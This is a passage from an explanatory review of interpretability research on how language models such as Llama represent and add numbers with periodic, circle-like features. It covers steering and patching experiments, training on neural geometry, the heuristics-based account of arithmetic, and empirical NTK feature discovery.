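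The 28 neurons account for most of the layer's contribution to answering these questions. Llama still gets half of the hours questions right without them, so other parts of the network must contribute. When Feucht and colleagues reworded the question to ask about the time of a flight, the other neurons in layer 18 mattered at least as much as the 28. Accuracy started at only 39.5% and fell to 23.0% without the 28 neurons and to 20.3% without all the others in the layer.

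Two of the 28 respond to whether the sum is odd or even. Removing these two moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, such as the months just before and after it. Short periods therefore help distinguish the correct answer from its neighbours, much as extra frequencies widen the margin in a small network.

### Steering at ten times the natural size

Feucht and colleagues also tried to set the sum directly. For each period, they moved the state at layer 18 to the angle of a chosen number. For example, the sum in "four months after March" is 7, so moving the state to the angles for 6 should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over many questions, this worked in all four tasks.

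Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times their natural size to get this effect. Steering worked for most targets in "seven months after January" but largely failed in "three months after January". They suggest that the waves at layer 18 may not fully override the calculations in later layers.

*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article by Goodfire, the company behind the study, presents steering as the proof that the model uses the circles. But the steering experiment made the circles ten times too large, and Goodfire concedes in a footnote that this makes its account "compelling, but incomplete". The later layers normally receive nothing like these enlarged circles, so the experiment shows that these directions can control the answer, but not how much they do so at their usual size. Patching between tasks is better evidence of that, because it copies values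 that the model produced itself.

### What a circle does not reveal

Llama represents the months on a circle and can add six to August, but it does not add by moving around that circle. A circular representation is therefore not enough to identify the algorithm. Further tests on Nanda and colleagues' transformer confirmed that it used the waves in its embedding to calculate. Similar tests on Llama indicated that it used different circles from the ones suggested by the arrangement of the months.

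Llama performs modular addition in a sense, because on the circle of period 10 it adds 8 and 6 to get 4. Goodfire compares the set of circles to a residue number system, which stores a number as its remainders for several moduli. McCracken and colleagues describe small networks similarly, but none of Llama's moduli at this stage is 12.

Something in the later layers must still turn 14 into February, which is the only step in the August question that involves a remainder modulo 12. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse this step. They also studied only one model and only questions that count forward, so the model might compute "four months before July" differently.

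### Training a model to sharpen its circles

If blurred circles cause some of Llama's errors, sharpening the circles should make the model more accurate. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* by training the model on the position of its internal states, without feedback on whether its answers were right.

They extended the months task to offsets of up to 95 and trained a small correction to the model's weights, using only questions with sums up to 24. In layer 18, they set ideal points for the starting month and the offset on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. The main part of the training loss measured how far the average state for each number was from its ideal point. A second part controlled how widely the individual states spread around that average.

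In their other task, the model has to predict when a line will end in text with lines of fixed width. Llama represents the number of characters since the last line break on a helix. Gurnee and colleagues had earlier found a similar helix in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Removing three directions that contain the helix greatly increased the errors, while removing three random directions had little effect.

| Model | Months: accuracy | Line breaks: average error |
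|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% | 13.5 characters |
| Trained on correct answers | 71.9% | 4.6 characters |
| Trained only on the geometry | 73.3% | 7.3 characters |
| Original, with the sharpened coordinates patched in | 37.3% | 12.9 characters |

Training on the geometry alone improved performance on both tasks, and on the months task it matched ordinary training. Training on correct answers also made the circles for the sum sharper, although it wasn't designed to do so. Todd and colleagues think their results support the earlier explanations.

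However, copying only the sharpened coordinates into the original model had almost no effect (last row), which suggests that sharper circles are not enough to improve the answers. On the month problems, copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most recovered most of the gain. Training towards better circles therefore also changed something outside them, and that change accounts for most of the improvement. This is compatible with Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama often computes the right sum before giving the wrong month.

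### Addition as a collection of partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue instead, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, that a language model adds using many neurons that each follow a simple rule, rather than a general procedure. They call these rules a "bag of heuristics". A neuron might respond when one of the inputs lies in a certain range, or raise the logits of answers that fit a pattern. No single rule determines the answer, but many of them together support the correct one.

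The rules can be rough. Nikankin and colleagues classify one neuron in layer 30 as favouring results from 4 to 6, but the number tokens it promotes most include 948, 891 and 349 as well as the expected 5, 05 and 005.

This account and the wave-based account overlap more than they first appear to. One of Feucht and colleagues' 28 neurons has a period of 5. One of its two lists of input weights responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other responds when the offset is one more than a multiple of five. That is only a partial rule, but when Feucht and colleagues added the outputs of all the neurons with period 5, the total pointed roughly to the correct place on the circle. The rules for period 5 thus together calculate the sum modulo 5.

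Rules about ranges are harder to explain this way. A wave of period 100 changes slowly, so a neuron that follows it could look like one that detects a range of sums. Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods, because most of the errors with the 28 neurons alone occurred when both numbers were large. The missing neurons could equally well detect ranges without following any wave. One could test this by checking whether they respond again when the sum is a full period larger.

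Llama's behaviour partly supports both sides. Patching a sum from one task into another works far more often than it would if the tasks used unrelated sets of rules. But accuracy fell from 81% to 19% when Feucht and colleagues asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth, and a general method for adding to a month should not depend so much on the wording. The model may use a shared method for the sum and less reliable rules for recognising when to use it and what to do with the result.

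### Looking for features in the tangent kernel

All these studies of language models relied on someone already knowing to look for waves. Jennifer Lin tried to find a method that works without this knowledge. The method computes the eigenvectors of a trained network's neural tangent kernel. Lin's post *Finding features in neural networks with the empirical NTK* starts from a conjecture that a linear model built from this kernel can sometimes approximate the trained network well. If so, the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues might correspond to the features the network uses.

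Modular addition was a good test of the method in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) because the features were already known. In a small network trained on the task, a few eigenvalues of the empirical neural tangent kernel (NTK) were far larger than the rest, and their eigenvectors matched the network's Fourier features. The method also recovered the known features of a second toy model, built to study how networks store more features than they have neurons. A later version of the paper added a one-layer transformer, where the leading eigenvectors matched the frequencies used by that particular network. This match improved fastest near the time of grokking.

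Any kernel that treats all shifts of the numbers alike has waves as eigenvectors, whatever the network has learned, which makes the wave eigenvectors less surprising. The result for the transformer is more informative because its frequencies depend on the random initialization, so we cannot predict them from symmetry alone.

The later version also applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a language model with 270 million weights. Some of the model's leading eigenvectors seemed understandable. This result is harder to judge than the one for modular addition, because nobody has a list of the correct features for a language model.

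Lin then tried to explain why the method had worked, using mean-field theory, which describes a very wide network by the average behaviour of its neurons. Lin wanted to know whether two observations from modular addition would hold more generally. In modular addition, a gap opens between the leading eigenvalues and the rest once the network has learned its features, and the eigenvectors rotate towards those features during learning. Lin worked through an earlier analysis of the state that a noisy form of training settles into, and carried out a new one that follows the network over time. In *Progress Report*, Lin (2026) announced on 25 November that finding features with the kernel would no longer be a priority.

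### Which parts of the small-network account have been tested

The parts of the account that concern trained weights have had the most testing in language models, with mixed results:

| Finding in small networks | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|
| The network represents numbers as waves | found in several models |
| Each neuron has one main frequency | true of the 28 neurons in Llama's layer 18 |
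| Neurons of one frequency together give the angle of the sum | roughly true of the same neurons |
| Removing the waves destroys the network's accuracy | removing the 28 neurons lowers it, but not to the level of guessing |
| The cycle on which numbers lie is the one used for adding | false for months, weekdays and hours in Llama |

None of these studies of language models offers anything like the exact logits of He and colleagues' network or the compact proofs of Wu and colleagues. Feucht and colleagues trace only one of their model's 32 layers, and they do not explain how the model converts the sum to the month.

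These studies also do not test the equations for how training selects frequencies. Nikankin and colleagues report that partial rules already accounted for much of the arithmetic accuracy at earlier stages of training, but this does not show why those rules developed. Todd and colleagues trained a model that already had circles, and they chose the target positions themselves. Todd and colleagues also cite Karkada and colleagues (2026), who trace such geometry to symmetries in the statistics of text. That work concerns what the data favour, which is only part of what a theory of training has to explain.

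Different language models have repeatedly learned periods such as 2, 5 and 10, probably because people write numbers in base ten, whereas the key frequencies in small networks trained on one-hot inputs vary with the random initialization. Kunin and colleagues' theory predicts that when some frequencies are stronger in the data, a network learns the strongest first. To test a similar prediction in a language model, researchers would need to measure how strongly each period occurs in the training text, then check whether the circles for the strongest periods appear first in checkpoints saved during pretraining.
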